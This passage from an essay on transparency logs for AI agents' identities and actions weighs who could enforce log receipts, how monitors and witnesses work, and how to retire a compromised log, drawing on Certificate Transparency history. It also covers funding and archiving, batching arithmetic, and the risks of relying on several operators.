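| Tool server (a service that agents call) | The agent's request | What the agent does with other services |
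| Insurer | Cover, or a claim | Uninsured agents |
| Large buyer | Its own contracts | Everyone else's dealings |

Payment networks have the most useful power, because they can change behaviour without refusing payments. In October 2015 the American card networks began charging losses from counterfeit cards to whichever side, shop or card issuer, had not adopted chip technology. A network could treat agents the same way and make shops bear the loss when an agent without two receipts commits fraud. But a few companies dominate card payments, which makes it easier for governments to pressure them. In December 2010, after American officials had condemned WikiLeaks, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to it without a court order. A network that decided which agent logs to accept would be open to the same pressure, and it might also favour a log of its own.

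Cloud hosts could cut off an agent that was attacking someone, which no payment network could do. But they would first have to tell agents apart from the other software on their machines. They have the worst conflict of interest, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models or agents and would be deciding which of their rivals' agents could run.

Tool servers are the only candidates that observe the action directly. In the design by Nguyen and Husain, the organisation receiving a request already checks the sender's identity and certificate, so requiring log receipts as well would be a small addition. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service also writes the record. It signs a receipt for what the agent asked it to do, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. A misbehaving agent therefore can't alter the record afterwards.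 But a customer who lost money would need the owner to decrypt the receipt or the service to provide its own copy.

Most companies that run tool servers are too small to turn business away. The large servers, such as email and code-hosting services, often belong to companies with their own agents, and those companies could use a logging rule to keep competitors out.

Insurers usually refuse coverage after the damage is done. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's cyber insurance, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Insurers could ask customers about agent logs as they ask about multi-factor authentication. But a liability insurer pays when someone successfully sues its customer, so it may be as reluctant as the customer to have the evidence in a public log.

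Large buyers can act sooner. In 2018 Walmart gave its suppliers of leafy greens about a year to start recording on a shared ledger where their produce came from. The ledger ran on IBM's system. The danger is that a buyer that can force its suppliers to use a log can also choose who runs it. A government buying software for its ministries would have the same power.

Payment networks are probably the best place to start for identity receipts, provided at least two of them agree on one list of logs and none of them runs a log on it. Tool servers would have to handle most receipts for actions, because only they receive the agent's requests.

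### Witnesses and monitors

Operators shouldn't be the only witnesses of their own logs, and readers have to count witnesses with the same owner as one, for the reasons given earlier. Universities, consumer groups and rival governments could all run witnesses cheaply. Monitors cost more because they read the entries, but an identity log could support a small market for monitoring. Firms already pay for alerts about certificates issued in their name, and many would pay to hear that somebody had registered an agent under their name.

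ANS has the most detailed rules for monitors. Monitors publish signed reports with cryptographic proof, and the registration authority checks each finding itself. If it confirms the finding, it first has the agent removed from search listings, which it can undo, before considering permanent revocation. But the authority must not act on a report from only one monitor. This rule stops a malicious monitor from getting a competitor's agent delisted, but it also gives a captured authority an excuse to ignore the only monitor that noticed a problem. One report should be enough if its proof is valid.

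### Removing a log without voiding its receipts

On 3 May 2020 DigiCert announced that an intruder had broken into the systems of its CT2 log the evening before. Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, attributed the breach to a newly disclosed flaw in Salt, the software that managed the log's servers. The intruder could have requested the log's signing key, but ran other programs on the machines and apparently didn't realise the key was accessible. DigiCert couldn't prove whether the intruder had taken the key, so it assumed they had. Its other logs ran on separate systems and were unaffected.

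Anyone with the key to DigiCert Log Server 2 could sign receipts for certificates that the log would never publish. Even so, Chrome didn't cancel the log's receipts. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, wrote that canceling them would have made millions of certificates fail. Chrome instead retired the log, so its old receipts still counted, but only if the certificate also had a receipt from a log in good standing.

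The cut-off for those old receipts was the moment the log stopped accepting entries, about a day after the break-in. When another participant asked why Chrome would accept receipts from the day in between, O'Brien answered that an earlier cut-off would have broken certificates without protecting anyone, since each certificate also depended on another log. O'Brien was right, but only because every certificate already needed a second receipt.

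An agent log could do better by putting an inclusion proof in each receipt. Suppose the travel firm registers its agent in March and a thief steals the log's key in June. If the receipt is only a signed promise, nobody can distinguish it from one the thief backdated. But if the receipt proves that the registration was covered by a tree head that witnesses countersigned in March, it can still be trusted after the theft.

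None of the registry designs is ready for this. ANS warns that if the log's key is compromised, "every sealed record in the log becomes untrustworthy", and it doesn't describe how readers would retire the log. AGTP-LOG doesn't specify how old proofs would survive a change of key, and leaves that to a later version.

Removing a log is also easier if its entries expire. ANS registrations expire, though the example in the draft lasts seven months. Most of Chrome's new certificates will last no more than 47 days, and DeBlasio encourages issuers to make them last seven days. If agents had to renew that often, nearly all of them would leave a bad log within weeks, without an emergency replacement.

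### Money and archives

A log with many operators can still fail for lack of interest. The Sovrin Foundation oversaw a shared ledger for digital identities, which a group of organisations called stewards kept running. In its shutdown notice, the Sovrin Foundation (2025) reported that no new organisations had joined in 2024 to submit entries, and that upgrading the stewards' machines had taken up resources. The foundation dissolved in May 2025. The ledger was still available to the public the following January (Sovrin Foundation, 2026), but a bank deciding whether to trust an agent today would need more than past entries.

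Certificate logs also offer weak guarantees that records will stay available. Valsorda advises new operators to plan on staying for at least three years. Once Chrome retires a log, Google no longer expects the operator to keep it online and encourages the operator to delete the log's key. The draft by Benjamin and colleagues for Chrome's next kind of certificate lets operators and mirrors discard entries that expired long ago. That makes sense for certificates, but a dispute over what an agent did could reach court years later.

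The sums needed are modest. Five logs would cost about half a million dollars over ten years, plus staff, if each cost the roughly $10,000 a year that Geomys pays for Tuscolo. AI companies could pay the money into a trust in advance, so they couldn't later threaten to withdraw it. A library or national archive could hold the old entries, and the rules should require operators to give it a full copy of their logs before they close. None of the proposals for agent logs sets aside money or names an archive.

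Instead of raising money, Chrome will make certificate authorities do some of the work. DeBlasio writes that there are "few incentives to operate a CT log", so the authorities will, at least at first, have to run mirrors that all other authorities can use. Agent platforms could likewise have to mirror their rivals' logs before their own agents are accepted. The platforms would then constantly see one another's entries, so this arrangement would suit a log of hashes much better than a log of readable actions.

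### A million actions a minute

Batching can keep the amount of data sent to such a log small, even for a very busy platform. If a platform's agents take a million actions a minute, the platform can hash a record of each action with a separate random value, build a Merkle tree from the million hashes, and send only the root to two of five logs.

```
actions a day:                       1,000,000 × 1,440 = 1.44 billion
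submissions a day without batching:  1.44 billion × 2  = 2.88 billion
submissions a day with batching:     1,440 × 2         = 2,880
most that any one log receives:      1,440
average for each log:                2,880 / 5         = 576
```

Without batching, a log that received every action would have to take in nearly 17,000 entries a second, more than IPng Networks managed in its fastest load test. At 64 bytes per entry, it would grow by 92 gigabytes a day, compared with at most 92 kilobytes a day with batching.

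The travel firm can still prove a single purchase. In a batch of about a million records, 20 hashes link the record to the batch's root, and about 30 more link the root to the tree head of a log with a billion entries. The second log adds about another 30, so the proofs for both logs come to about 80 hashes, or 2.5 kilobytes.

Batching also improves privacy. The logs receive one root a minute whether the agents are busy or idle, so an investment fund that suddenly makes 900 trades no longer stands out. Log operators don't learn who the platform's customers are or see their network addresses. However, each proof contains the hash of a neighbouring action, possibly another customer's, which is another reason to use a random value for every record.

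An action may have to wait a minute for its batch to close, and an airline probably won't hold a seat that long while waiting for a proof. Closing a batch every second would fix this, and each log would still receive at most 86,400 roots a day.

More seriously, the platform still holds every action and decides what goes into each batch. If it leaves out 1,000 actions that embarrass it, the root looks no different from any other. If it loses a batch's tree, or says it has, nobody can prove that any of the million actions was in the batch unless they saved their own proofs. The platform should therefore send each proof to the customer and the other party as soon as the batch closes.

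Letting the platform choose any two of the five logs would also let it show conflicting records to different people. It could build two versions of the same minute's records, send the root of one to logs A and B and the root of the other to logs C and D, and then show one version to an airline and the other to a regulator. Each version would have two valid receipts. The operators of all four logs would have acted honestly, and their witnesses would find nothing wrong.

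One remedy is to number the batches and use the number to assign each batch to a pair of logs. Five logs make ten possible pairs, so each pair could correspond to one last digit. A monitor reading all five logs would need to check only a few thousand entries a day for duplicate numbers or misplaced batches. The rules would also need to provide a substitute for when a log is down, because each log belongs to four of the ten pairs.

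Missing actions are harder to deal with. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) says that before a company could claim to log every external action, it would have to compare its log, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach. Checking that the airline's sales appear in the log covers only one direction. Checking that each logged purchase appears in the airline's books would also catch invented purchases, but with batched hashes this works only if the platform hands over the records. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out actions that bypassed every recorded path.

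### The case against several operators

Adding operators creates more places where information can leak. If each of five operators had an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Because the entries are public, a thief would be after unpublished information, such as records of who submitted entries and who looked up which agent. Batching and receipts that agents carry with them reduce the amount of such information there is to steal. The risk of leaks is a much stronger objection to a shared log that holds readable records for a closed group of regulators.

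Cost is a weaker objection for batched hashes, but server bills exclude much of the work. Every operator has to read the gatekeepers' policies, update its software and answer for incidents, and every platform has to track which logs are acceptable. Certificate authorities have full-time staff for this, yet at least 16 of them issued certificates in 2025 that some browsers rejected.

Blame also becomes harder to assign. If an entry is missing, the platform can say it submitted the entry and the operators can say it never arrived. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the job of keeping records coherent across organisations to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. A log's rules could be more exact and hold the platform responsible until it has two receipts, and the operators after that. This would settle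 most disputes about single entries, but not disputes between an operator and a gatekeeper over why a log isn't on the list.

Some designers would do without a log. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) specifies records that anyone with a trusted key can check without contacting a log or any other service, because the companies using them may not have one. These records may well be enough for two firms that each keep signed copies of their dealings. They are less useful to outsiders, because a company that holds its own key can sign a new history later, and outsiders may have nothing to compare it with unless a dated entry exists elsewhere.

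The most damaging objection is that several operators may all depend on the same few firms. Feisty Duck, which publishes a security newsletter, found that after more than a decade of Certificate Transparency, logs run by five organisations held most of the world's certificates. Cloudflare warned in 2025, when there were six operators, that losing one or two logs could destabilise the whole system. Google plans to invite only operators that had a usable log in Chrome before February 2026 to help launch its new certificates, so the next system will start with much the same companies. Google argues that these operators have shown they can run such services reliably, which is true, but the plan also gives them a head start.

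Agent logs could become even more concentrated, because one company might supply the model, the cloud, the agent platform and a log. Before anyone relied on a group of five logs, an auditor could count how many would stop if Amazon's cloud went down, how many would be subject to orders from a single American court, and how many run the same software. If any of these counts is four, a platform that needs receipts from two logs will always get at least one from a log with that shared weakness.
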